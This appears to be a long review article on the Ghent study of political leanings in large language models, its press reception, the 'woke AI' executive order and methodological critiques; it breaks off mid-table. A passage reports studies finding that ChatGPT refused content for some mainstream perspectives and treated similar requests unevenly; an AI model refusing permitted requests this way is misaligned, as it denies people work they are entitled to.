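# How the press and researchers received the Ghent study "Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators"

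## What the study measured and how it changed before publication

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are built on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. People increasingly use these chatbots to look up information, including about politicians and political conflicts. In October 2024, researchers, most of them at Ghent University in Belgium, posted a preprint (a paper that has not yet passed peer review) comparing how LLMs from different companies and countries describe political figures. Newspapers reported on it and Elon Musk shared it on X. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) appeared in its final version in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence on 7 January 2026.

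Maarten Buyl is the study's first author. The last author, Tijl De Bie, is a professor at Ghent who heads its Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics group. He told the science news site PsyPost that companies were presenting their models as neutral, while people from different cultures disagree about what neutral means (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The team therefore set out to map how models differ from one another, and declined to say which are biased.

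Most earlier researchers had questioned the models directly, often with a political-orientation test, a fixed questionnaire that places the respondent on a political scale. Buyl's team objected that a model's answers can shift with small changes in a question's wording, and that ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, though they do ask it who somebody is.

### From a description to a rating

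The first version of *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, contains a worked example on Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked documents about government surveillance in 2013. The researchers prompted Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the American company Anthropic, with "Tell me about Edward Snowden". It returned a numbered list covering his work for the intelligence agencies, the leaks, the espionage charges and his asylum in Russia. One item was that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor.

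The researchers then opened a new conversation with the same model and pasted in the description, telling the model only that "someone" had written it. They asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden and allowed five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". The model answered "neutral".

The same procedure produced a rating of "positive" in Chinese. The Chinese description contrasted the view of Snowden as a hero with accusations from the US government, rather than with the view of him as a traitor, as the English one had. It ended with his deep influence on the privacy debate. The explanation generated with the rating cited these passages.

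The study used two-stage prompting. To choose the wording, the team tested variants of the prompts about 200 people and kept the combination that produced the fewest unusable answers. Models often refused when asked for a moral evaluation of the person, but starting a fresh conversation and referring to the person only as "someone" cut refusals considerably. The drawback is that each rating mixes how a model writes about a person with how it interprets what it has written.

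Two other models then checked the output. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each description with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article, to catch cases where a model had refused or had described the wrong person. The older GPT-3.5 extracted the rating when a model had added other text around it. In the published study, 257,417 of 307,307 responses remained after these checks and a further filter that removed people whom too few models could describe. When the researchers asked for a rating of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, the Russian model GigaChat replied that it would rather change the subject. Such an evasion may be politically revealing, but it contains no rating. The team kept refusals to describe people out of the scores and charted those refusals separately.

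### Who counts as a political person

The names came from Pantheon, a database of famous people built from Wikipedia. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (Yu, Ronen and colleagues, 2016) describes the original version, which covered 11,341 people with articles in more than 25 languages. The Ghent team used a larger 2020 release, which covered about 89,000 people.

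The researchers kept people with a full name who were born after 1850 and were alive in 1920 or later. For the published study, each person also needed a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They then ranked the remaining people with a popularity index that rises with the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the person and with non-English page views, and falls when those views fluctuate a lot.

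The popularity required for inclusion depended on a person's occupation. All 234 social activists, political scientists and diplomats were included regardless of popularity. Another 2,137 politicians and military personnel met a low threshold, and 533 people in occupations such as philosopher, judge and journalist met a higher one. The highest threshold applied to everyone else, and 1,087 people met it, more than a quarter of the final 3,991. The study's term for anyone on the list, "political person", is therefore broad enough to include the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

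To see patterns across so many people, the team gave each person ideology tags for positions associated with them, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. The researchers adapted their 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, whose coding scheme political scientists use to analyse party programmes, and added tags for attitudes to China and Russia. GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and decided whether each tag applied.

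Snowden received eight tags, including freedom and human rights, democracy, a negative view of the United States and a positive view of Russia. A model that describes him warmly therefore raises its averages for both friends of Russia and defenders of human rights, regardless of which tag prompted the warmth. Such distortions may largely cancel out when hundreds of people share a tag, but not necessarily when only a few do.

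### From ratings to relative positions

The researchers converted the five ratings to scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with "very negative" at 0. For each respondent, meaning one model prompted in one language, they averaged the scores of all the people who share a tag. This gave each respondent 61 averages, one per tag.

They then centred these averages, because every model rates some tags higher and some respondents rate everyone more generously. The centred score is the original average, minus the mean for that tag, minus the mean for that respondent, plus the mean of all scores. An invented example with two models and two tags shows the effect.

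| | Environmentalism | Law and order |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, average rating | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model B, average rating | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model A, centred | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Model B, centred | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Model B rated the two groups identically, but after centring it leans towards law and order because Model A leans the other way. If both models had rated environmentalists 0.15 higher, at 0.95 and 0.75, the mean for the tag would also have risen by 0.15. Centring would then have subtracted the increase, leaving the bottom two rows of the table unchanged.

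The method measures a model's position relative to the other models tested. If every model in the panel strongly favoured environmentalists, the centred scores would not show it. Some of the later comparisons skip the centring and compare two groups of models directly, but the researchers still looked for tags on which the gap between the groups was unusual compared with the gap for everyone else.

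### Three versions

The paper went through two preprint versions before the journal article.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 (journal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Political persons | 4,339 | 3,991 | 3,991 |
| Languages | English, Chinese | Six UN languages | Six UN languages |
| Respondents analysed | 32 | 77 | 77 |
| Includes xAI's Grok | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract on models and their creators' worldview | Results "show" that a model's stance "often reflects" it | Results "show" that it "appears to reflect" it | Results "suggest" that it "reflects" it |

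The study changed most between its first two versions. The first covered mostly American models, including four from Meta and three from OpenAI, and its non-Western models came from only three companies. The second included at most two models per company and added developers from Russia, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Germany. Only GPT-4o and two models from the French company Mistral appear in both. The list of people became shorter because each person now needed a Wikipedia summary in six languages instead of two.

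The journal article uses the same responses as the January 2025 version. The team collected them between 11 November and 12 December 2024, so they were more than a year old when the article appeared.

Some secondary pages give the wrong publication details for the study. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Buyl LLM Ideology Study*, for instance, says it appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. The page also says the models answered politically contested questions, a method the team avoided.

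### Results

In the first version, the language of the prompt made the most visible difference. The researchers placed all respondents on a two-dimensional map, and 14 of the 15 models prompted in both languages sat higher on the vertical axis in Chinese than in English, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0008). Respondents higher on the map tended to rate advocates of supply-side economics better and critics of China worse. Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law, two figures of the Hong Kong opposition, scored higher in English, while Deng Xiaoping scored higher in Chinese. A few differences made little sense, and Buyl and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the one in Princess Mafalda of Savoy's ratings. They wrote in their discussion that "all" LLMs favoured supporters of Chinese values when prompted in Chinese, which slightly overstates the result of 14 out of 15.

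Ratings in Chinese were also generally higher, by an average of 0.078, or just under a third of one step on the five-point scale. The team mentioned a known tendency among East Asian respondents to give more socially desirable answers in cross-cultural surveys. Centring removes this kind of general difference from the map.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which scores vary most, on the six-language data. The first direction accounts for 54.7% of the variance and the second for 11.3%. Buyl and colleagues interpreted the first as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and the second from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. These names are their own reading of the tags that weigh most. Respondents prompted in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and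 those prompted in the other three languages were towards the conservative end. Google's Gemini was near the progressive extreme, while Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic, were at the conservative extreme.

The percentages show how the differences are organised but don't measure their size. De Bie told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation, though he expected them to matter because of the scale of LLM use.

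Ratings also differed by the models' region of origin, most of all between models from Arab countries and the rest. The Arab models gave relatively low ratings to people tagged with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups, whom Western models rated relatively highly. Russian models were relatively favourable to people tagged with traditional morality, among others. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American group rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists far higher, while the people the Chinese group rated far higher were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

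In the smaller first study, the team compared Western and non-Western models in English only. Western models gave higher ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism, and the language of the prompt could not explain this difference. The later regional averages, by contrast, combine all the languages each model supports. All three Russian models worked only in Russian and English, so half of the "Russian" respondents were answering in Russian. In the journal article, the team acknowledges that region and language are closely linked and hard to separate.

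The researchers also compared American models in English, concentrating on the two at the extremes, Gemini and Grok. Gemini rated people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability higher than the other American models did. Grok, from Musk's company xAI, was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini.

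OpenAI received much more attention in the first version. There the team compared OpenAI's three models with all other Western LLMs and described a "distinctive ideological stance": they were relatively favourable to critics of the European Union, internationalism and the welfare state, and less favourable than the others to people tagged with human rights and equality. The pattern was mixed, since they also rated supporters of the European Union relatively well. Versions from January 2025 on compare one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with other American models only. The only finding described in the text is that it resembles Grok, and the details are in a supplementary chart. The two sets of results agree in direction, but a model's score depends on which models it is compared with. Gemini is so far to one side that including it pushes the score of any other American model somewhat towards the other.

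Chinese models also differed among themselves when prompted in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two also fell on opposite sides over the United States and Europe versus China and Russia. The team suggested that the models differed because Baidu builds for the domestic market while Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards, which is plausible but untested in the study.

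### What changed in the journal article

The numbers did not change between the January 2025 preprint and the journal article, but the team revised the wording and caveats. Besides softening the verb in the abstract, they replaced "moral assessments" in the main text with references to sentiment, or to how positively a description portrays someone. These terms match the second prompt more closely.

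Each model still rates its own descriptions, and Buyl and colleagues now defend the choice. Using one model to rate everything would have brought that model's ideology into every score. Having every model rate every description could have helped to separate slant in the descriptions from slant in the ratings, but the team judged this too expensive and too hard to analyse soundly. The published results therefore still mix the two.

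The researchers are also more open about the tags in the journal article. They spot-checked GPT-4's decisions by hand but did not systematically measure whether human coders would agree with them, and they acknowledge that using English Wikipedia may give the tags a Western slant. Both preprints state that tagging errors reduce the statistical significance of the findings, which would make the reported results cautious. The journal article instead states that the errors do not reduce significance, because every model is tested on the same people with the same tags, and that they can only influence which patterns are found. Using the same tags for every model protects the comparison between models, but it does less to ensure that the patterns are named correctly, since a group of people with the wrong tag can still produce a real difference that is then misdescribed.

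The article describes several other limits. Western people, especially Americans, are overrepresented on the list, and Africans are underrepresented. A person's home region could distort the tag comparisons if models treat, say, European and Asian environmentalists differently. All queries came from a server in Belgium, and some providers may adapt answers to the user's location. The Arabic prompts used the formal written standard, which differs from the dialects most speakers use.

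The last limitation, which bears directly on the title, is that the researchers did not try to identify what causes the differences, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. They name two possible causes: the selection of training texts, and post-training, the later stages in which a maker shapes a model's behaviour, for example with human ratings of its answers. The study compares the models' output, and the only facts it records about their creators are each company's name and where it is based.

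## How the press, Elon Musk and the authors interpreted the findings

A screenshot of the study's first page went viral on X in the autumn of 2024, according to an article in the Spanish newspaper El País that the Ecuadorian news site Primicias republished as *ChatGPT es de derecha y Gemini de izquierda* ("ChatGPT is right-wing and Gemini left-wing"). The screenshot reached Elon Musk, who shared the study with the caption "Imagine an all-powerful woke AI", as quoted in *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?* (De Bie, 2026). Musk posted it between 24 October, when the preprint appeared, and 10 November, when the Spanish broadcaster Telecinco mentioned the post.

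### Musk's "woke AI"

"Woke" is now mostly a dismissive word for progressive politics, but Musk had some grounds in the preprint for using it. Buyl and colleagues had themselves linked Gemini's preferences to the term. Their co-author Iris Dominguez-Catena, of the Public University of Navarre in Spain, called Gemini "woke" in El País, citing its favourable treatment of people who had defended minorities and equality. Dominguez-Catena added that Gemini's leaning was more stable than any other model's.

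The rest of the preprint fits the caption less well. OpenAI's models differed from other Western models in roughly the opposite direction from Gemini, and non-Western models as a group rated people associated with human rights and equality lower than Western models did. Musk's worry about an "all-powerful" AI also concerns a future system, whereas the study measured how 2024 chatbots described people.

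De Bie thinks Musk's post implied that Grok is the most neutral model. The caption doesn't mention Grok, and the preprint could not have supported that conclusion because the team had not yet tested it. El País attributed the omission to technical difficulties and noted that Musk had created Grok expressly to counter what he called the left-wing ideology of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The team later added Grok and found it at the opposite end of the American models from Gemini. Anyone who takes Gemini's position as a sign of its maker's politics has to interpret Grok's the same way.

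That doesn't place Grok on the political right. The researcher David Rozado gave eleven political-orientation tests to 24 models, and most of them, including Grok, scored left of centre, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be more conservative than its American competitors and still score left of centre on a fixed questionnaire.

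Musk has also blamed left-wing bias in AI on "woke" training data. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) cites this claim and similar ones by Donald Trump as a sign that chatbots are becoming a partisan issue. Most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about which way chatbots lean. As the paper's title indicates, a chatbot persuades people less once they perceive it as biased, so a claim like Musk's can affect how people respond to a chatbot whether or not the claim is accurate.

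### The first reports, in Discover and on Telecinco

Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists* came out in the same month as the preprint. The magazine presented chatbots as successors to newspapers, television and search engines in filtering what the public learns, and suggested that any hope of neutral AI "could already be lost". Most of its account is accurate. It reprinted the Snowden prompts, explained that each model rated its own description, and repeated the team's warning against treating the results as an accusation of bias. For OpenAI, it reported "mixed support" for the European Union, internationalism and the welfare state, which is closer to the preprint than the right-wing label that followed a month later.

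Discover misdescribed the ideology tags. The researchers tagged the people the models described, but Discover reported that they had labelled each response with the model's sentiment towards, for example, the European Union. The researchers never asked the models about the EU. A reader of Discover could easily conclude that ChatGPT had expressed doubts about the EU, when it had only described some of the EU's critics more warmly than other models did.

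Telecinco interviewed Dominguez-Catena for *ChatGPT 'muestra' su ideología cuando se le pregunta por personajes controvertidos* ("ChatGPT 'shows' its ideology when asked about controversial figures"). Telecinco reported that OpenAI and then other companies had restricted chatbots from giving political opinions, but that the wording of an innocent-looking description can still convey one. Dominguez-Catena explained that the team used a single neutral wording throughout because small changes to the question had altered the answers.

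Telecinco stated the conclusion more strongly than the preprint did. It wrote that each model's ideological line "coincides" with that of its creators, whereas the wording in the abstract was "often reflects". It also quoted Dominguez-Catena as saying that answers in Chinese were closer to the Chinese government and more favourable to Marxism. The preprint supports the claim about Marxism, but its evidence on China was uneven. Critics of China scored significantly lower in Chinese than in English, but the higher scores for its supporters were only marginally significant.

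Dominguez-Catena also mistakenly told Telecinco that "another AI" had evaluated the answers, and El País repeated the error. Each model evaluated its own answers in a new conversation, so the scores did not come from a single outside model, as both articles claim they did.

### Whether ChatGPT is right-wing and Gemini left-wing

El País published its article on 27 November 2024. The article's text is more careful than the headline Primicias used. It quotes the preprint's contrast between OpenAI's models and the "more progressive" preferences of other Western models, and adds that ChatGPT is less favourable to supranational organisations and welfare policies, both of which the left values.

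The headline presents this comparison as an absolute position on the political spectrum. Buyl and colleagues had compared OpenAI's three models with the other Western ones, so the result depends on the positions of those other models. If they are all well to the left of the average voter, OpenAI's models could be to the right of them and still be left-wing. Attitudes to the EU are also a poor guide, since parties on both the far left and the far right oppose it, and OpenAI's models rated the EU's supporters relatively well too. The team had cautioned that differences between models may not follow the left-right divide at all.

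Audits with a fixed reference point contradict the right-wing label for ChatGPT. Rozado's tests included OpenAI's chatbots, and most models came out left of centre. More recently, the Washington Post checked whether popular chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political matters. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented both left-leaning and right-leaning ones, as Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* This reverses the order in the headline, but it doesn't show that the order was wrong in 2024, because the companies have since replaced their models and the Post asked a different kind of question. Among the models the Ghent team tested, Gemini was more progressive than ChatGPT, but nothing in the study shows that ChatGPT was right-wing.

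El País also confused the models' origin with the prompt language in its passage on China. It reported that Western models rated the Hong Kong opposition figures Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law more highly, and that those who did best "in Chinese" were Yang Shangkun, China's president at the time of the Tiananmen massacre, and Lei Feng, a soldier whom the Communist Party made into an icon. In the preprint, these names come from comparing results for Chinese and English prompts, averaged over models from all countries. The same list complicates the article's contrast between democracy and dictatorship, because the people who scored higher in English included Seishirō Itagaki and Tomoyuki Yamashita, Japanese generals of the Second World War, and Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police.

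The effect of language surprised the researchers. Dominguez-Catena told El País that a model should in principle learn a language separately from facts, so it should give the same information about Lai in whatever language the question is asked.

### PsyPost on the journal article

Dolan's PsyPost article of 26 February 2026 covered the journal version of the study. He described the design correctly, including that each model rated its own descriptions, and warned readers against concluding that one group of models is correct and the others are biased. He also cited MIT research in which chatbots gave more individualistic and analytical answers in English and paid more attention to relationships and context in Chinese. That research supports the idea that language affects a chatbot's answers, although it concerns cultural style rather than politics.

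Dolan mistakenly wrote that models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured people associated with free-market economics. Buyl and colleagues reported that pattern for prompts in Arabic, which they also gave to models from American, French and Chinese companies. Dolan also took the gap between Gemini and Grok as a sign that corporate culture shapes these systems. That may be true, but the study did not investigate the companies themselves.

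Dutch-language searches turned up no article on the study in the Flemish press, though they did not go through each newspaper's archive.

### Why the authors reject the "bias" reading

Bias has to be measured from a reference point, and Buyl and colleagues argue that any they chose would be arbitrary. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He accepted that a chatbot can set out several viewpoints for balance, but said it will always have to emphasise some things over others. The English and Chinese descriptions of Snowden, for example, both mentioned the view of him as a hero but paired it with different criticisms.

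The team has not always kept to this position in public. Dominguez-Catena told Telecinco that Gemini has a bias ("sesgo") in favour of people who worked for peace or for the equality of minorities. Buyl told El País that the results "confirm" that no LLM is entirely neutral, but a comparison between models cannot establish that. If two models' descriptions of the same people differ, they cannot both match a single neutral point, but one of them might. To rule that out, Buyl needs the philosophical premise that no such point exists.

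The paper takes this premise from Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and above all Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist. Mouffe criticises the idea of neutrality and defends "agonistic pluralism", a model of democracy in which opposing views compete openly and nobody tries to suppress their differences. On this view, it is healthy for chatbots to have different leanings, and the danger is that a few come to dominate. Buyl and colleagues warn that if one model dominates in a country or language, the texts available there may shift towards its leanings.

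The authors therefore suggest that organisations using LLMs for cultural, legal, political or journalistic work should consider a model's ideology when choosing one, along with its cost and accuracy. They say regulators could make companies disclose design choices that affect ideology, prevent monopolies, and encourage local models, especially for languages with little training text. They also suggest that companies could build models whose position users can adjust. They advise against legal requirements of neutrality, because whoever enforces such a rule also decides what counts as neutral, and could use it to restrict speech and access to information.

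Discover made a firmer case for regulation than the paper, which says only that regulators "may focus" on transparency. The magazine reported that other forms of regulation "will be needed" because neutrality is probably out of reach, and added its own view that the absence of regulation was unlikely to be a good thing. It also feared that chatbots could polarise societies more powerfully than social media have. The study provides no evidence on that, as it did not test how the descriptions affect readers.

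### "Freedom of AI"

El País suggested that people consult several AI models, as they once consulted several newspapers. Buyl called this good advice and suggested that freedom of the press might have a counterpart in a "freedom of AI", under which regulators would not try to control a model's ideology. De Bie developed the idea in his 2026 essay, which Ghent University published in connection with a public event on AI. He begins with John Milton, who in 1644 attacked an English law that required official approval to print a book. Milton argued that undesirable information would spread anyway and that a government monopoly was incompatible with the search for truth.

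De Bie sees the same impulse in three places today. China forbids AI to contradict socialist values, the US government buys only AI that it considers neutral, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of large models to identify and reduce "systemic risks" before release. He thinks that term is so vague that the European Commission could use it to steer what the public gets to read. He proposes instead to give developers as much freedom as existing law allows and to strengthen the laws that break up monopolies.

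The comparison with Milton's time fits Europe only loosely. The English censors approved or rejected each book, whereas the AI Act, even as De Bie describes it, makes companies assess the risks of a model as a whole. De Bie's objection is strongest if officials in practice treat unwelcome opinions as a systemic risk, but he gives no example of that. The essay also leaves out the disclosure rules that he and his co-authors had recommended. His argument depends on users knowing how models lean when they choose between them, which would be harder without those rules.

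Discover had used the same comparison with newspapers as a warning. It expected that people would choose chatbots that match their views, as they do with newspapers and television channels, and that powerful individuals would want to own one. Breaking up monopolies would address the concentration of ownership but would not stop people from choosing chatbots this way.

Competition may not produce much variety either. Rozado's 24 models came from several competing companies, yet most of them answered on the same side of the political centre. The Ghent data can't show whether the market offers enough choice, because centring the data removes any leaning that all the models share. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia who was not involved in the study, told El País that he would like models to be more ideologically varied than humanity, excluding only abominable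 opinions. He feared that AI could otherwise concentrate the world's views around two or three centres set by political and cultural blocs. His exception would still require someone to decide which opinions are abominable.

### The case for requiring neutrality

The most prominent attempt to require neutrality is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to get information, and that ideological aims built into a model can make its output less accurate. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, and a model that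 refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races.

The order applies only to LLMs that federal agencies buy, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. This weakens the analogy with the press. A reader can switch newspapers, but a citizen dealing with an agency cannot choose which model its staff use, which is a reason to hold that model to a stricter standard than one on the open market.

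Its definition of neutrality also avoids part of De Bie's objection. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. These rules depend largely on what developers intend and disclose, so an agency can apply them without first deciding where the political centre is. A company can meet the disclosure requirement by sharing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Buyl and colleagues had proposed similar transparency.

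The rules for carrying out the order keep that emphasis. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance only makes vendors explain how they build, train and modify their models, and doesn't ban any particular model. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May 2026.

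The order's wording nevertheless supports the authors' fear of political abuse. The order demands neutrality but takes a side in its opening paragraphs by calling diversity, equity and inclusion, the only dogma it names, one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice, since it surely cannot mean that algorithms should favour discrimination. The order also allows an agency to cancel a contract for non-compliance and charge the company for removing the model. A cautious company may therefore adjust its model to what it thinks the current administration wants, even though the guidance calls only for information.

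Some researchers argue for a standard without singling out one ideology. Motoki et al. (2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a "concerning misalignment" of values. The direction and strength of ChatGPT's lean varied by theme. It also repeatedly refused to produce content representing certain mainstream perspectives, on the grounds of misinformation or bias. Motoki et al. warn that such systems could deepen social divisions without proper safeguards. De Bie's objection that other cultures would choose a different standard applies here too, but it matters less for a chatbot serving people in one country. A more serious problem is that the average citizen can be wrong about facts, so a model that closely tracks public opinion may have to give up some accuracy.

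Refusals can be checked for uneven treatment without knowing what the average citizen thinks. If a chatbot will write an essay for one side of a debate but not the other, it is treating similar requests differently, wherever the centre lies, though people may still dispute whether the requests are really similar. De Bie claims that perfect neutrality cannot be defined, but people can still recognise that some answers are more lopsided than others. He himself referred to offering "a more balanced perspective", which implies that balance comes in degrees.

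This matters most directly in elections. Researchers at a Danish national AI centre found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favor certain parties when users ask whom to vote for, as the University of Copenhagen reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). The researchers consider chatbots unsuitable for voting advice. Having chatbots with different leanings to choose from would do little for a voter who asks only one.

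## Does the study measure ideology, and does it come from the creators?

The study's title is accurate only if the ratings reveal ideology and that ideology comes from the model's creators. Few published critiques directly address the rating method, but the paper itself gives grounds for several objections, and later experiments are relevant to both questions.

### A model as judge of its own text

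A user who asks a chatbot about a politician sees the description but not the rating. Suppose two models write the same paragraph about a dissident, and one rates it "neutral" while the other rates it "positive". Their scores differ by 0.25, although their users would read identical text. Centring removes this difference only if the second model rates everyone higher by the same amount. Buyl and colleagues count such a gap as ideology because they consider how a model judges a text to be part of its position. This definition is defensible, but the worry that chatbots influence their readers concerns only the descriptions.

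Self-rating can also hide a slant. A model that routinely writes admiringly about Deng Xiaoping may rate that tone "neutral" because it is typical of the model's output, while an outsider would rate it "positive".

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used an outside rater in a similar experiment. Each model commented on US Supreme Court justices, American journalists and Western political leaders in response to 15 different prompts per person, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every text negative, neutral or positive. The Ghent team rejected a single rater because its ideology would affect every score. That bias matters less when comparing models, because a rater biased against a politician will tend to mark down every model's description of him, leaving the differences largely intact. The rater could still fail to detect a slant it shares. The Ghent team has published its data,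 so other researchers could rerate the descriptions with one or more outside models and see which differences remain.

Some differences in the ratings may also come from how models use the scale rather than from ideology. Buyl and colleagues found that the German model Teuken chose "very negative" unusually often, and that ratings in Arabic and Chinese were higher on average than in the other languages. They decided against correcting individual ratings for this. Every respondent rated Nicholas Winton, who rescued Jewish children before the Second World War, "very positive", so lowering the Chinese ratings would have created a false disagreement about him.

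Averages per tag may have the same problem. Suppose one respondent's ratings average 0.8 for human rights activists and 0.5 for corrupt politicians, and a more generous respondent would rate both 0.3 higher. The scale ends at 1, so the second respondent's averages are 1.0 and 0.8. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, and after centring the second respondent appears to lean away from activists, but only because the scale capped its ratings of them. This effect could make Arabic and Chinese prompts look more conservative than they are. It can't fully explain the pattern, because Russian prompts produced the least positive ratings and were also at the conservative end.

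### Errors in the tags

Mistaken tags would affect some of the findings much more than others. The team compared Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English using ratings of individuals, so the finding about Hong Kong politicians and human rights activists would hold even if every tag were wrong. The regional profiles and the contrast between Gemini and Grok do depend on the tags.

The team itself calls the tag "involved in corruption" subjective. GPT-4 assigned it from English Wikipedia, but a politician whom Wikipedia presents as corrupt may be known elsewhere as the victim of a political trial. Models from Arab countries rated people with this tag relatively highly. Those ratings could reflect tolerance of corruption or a different view of who is corrupt. The team replies that tagging errors don't reduce statistical significance, but that doesn't show which explanation is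 right.

Russian models were relatively favourable both to people tagged as friendly to the United States and to people tagged as hostile to it, which Buyl and colleagues call somewhat contradictory. The contradiction might disappear if both groups shared another trait, such as country or profession.

### Bad facts and missing facts

Some of the people on the list, such as extremists and mafiosi, did terrible things, so a model can describe them negatively and rate them low without having an ideology. The comparative design addresses much of this objection, because the models describe the same people and only the differences between them count. The team also wanted to measure which facts each model selects.

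However, a model may omit a fact because it never learned it. GPT-4o checked the descriptions against Wikipedia, but it was told to accept any text that "vaguely" referred to the same person, even if details were wrong. A description that left out a conviction or a massacre could pass. The team considered the risk of bias from GPT-4o negligible because it judged only whether a response was proper. That resolves the concern about GPT-4o's politics, but not about gaps in the other models' knowledge.

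Smaller models generally know less, and model size varied with region, so differences between regions may partly reflect size. The models ranged from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The most striking regional difference is based on two Arab models, Jais with 30 billion parameters and Silma with 9 billion. El País reported in 2024, in an article republished by Primicias, that the two Arab models then in the study were too small to give significant results.

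Missing descriptions can also shift the averages. Google's content filter blocked Gemini's description of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which removed him from Gemini's scores but not necessarily from those of other models. If a filter mostly blocks descriptions of reviled people, the model's average scores for those people's tags will rise.

### One wording and an unknown user

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, describe the Ghent study as close to their own. They object that none of the earlier studies they discuss separated the effects of language, model and topic, or measured them on open-ended text. The Ghent team acknowledges that it did not separate these effects, but the objection about open-ended text is unfair, because the team had its models write free descriptions and then rate them.

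Their results also cast doubt on using a single wording. For each topic and language, they gave each model ten different requests for a neutral text. Differences between texts that shared a model, language and topic made up 88% of the variation in where the neutral texts fell. The requests differed in genre and subtopic, though, so they varied more than paraphrases of "Tell me about Edward Snowden" would.

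The Ghent team used one wording per language, and averaging over thousands of people can't remove a bias that the wording introduces for all of them. The English prompt asks the model to "tell me about" the person, and the follow-up asks what the writer would "think" of them. The Chinese prompt asks for "information" about the person, and its follow-up asks how the writer would "evaluate" them.

The prompts also contain no information about the user's politics. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* found that models' answers about Brazilian political content shifted left or right to match the leaning that the prompt attributed to the user. The Ghent ratings therefore describe a default position, which may change once a conversation reveals who is asking. The prompt's language could also be a clue to who the user is.

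### Who counts as a creator

De Bie told Dolan that the models' viewpoints appear to match "what are commonly perceived to be the ideological views of their creators". He was thus comparing the models with their creators' reputation. "Creators" could mean a company, its owner or its country, or, more loosely, the people who wrote the training text.

Buyl told El País, in the article on Primicias, that he suspected that pro-China leanings came more from the training text and that differences between Western models in English came more from post-training. José Hernández-Orallo had the impression that post-training with human feedback was becoming more important every day. He expected Chinese developers to use feedback and filters slanted towards the values of their country, and especially of its government.

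In the journal article, Buyl and colleagues argue that the regional differences reflect design choices as well as the texts available in each language. They list the selection of training texts as one of these choices, so their argument doesn't show which of the two guesses is right. They also note that the Russian model YandexGPT may reflect Russian texts more strongly because these make up more of its training data.

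### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested the guesses more directly. They chose seven models whose makers had released both a base version, trained only on text, and a chat version that had also gone through post-training. Each model read short accounts of conflicts between two countries and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shot down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace.

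The researchers used 28 pairs of countries and swapped the order of the names to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, since a model that favours one side should reverse its answer. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios met their main threshold for this reversal.

They expressed preferences in log-odds, where zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The four Chinese models scored as follows in English.

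| Model and maker | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
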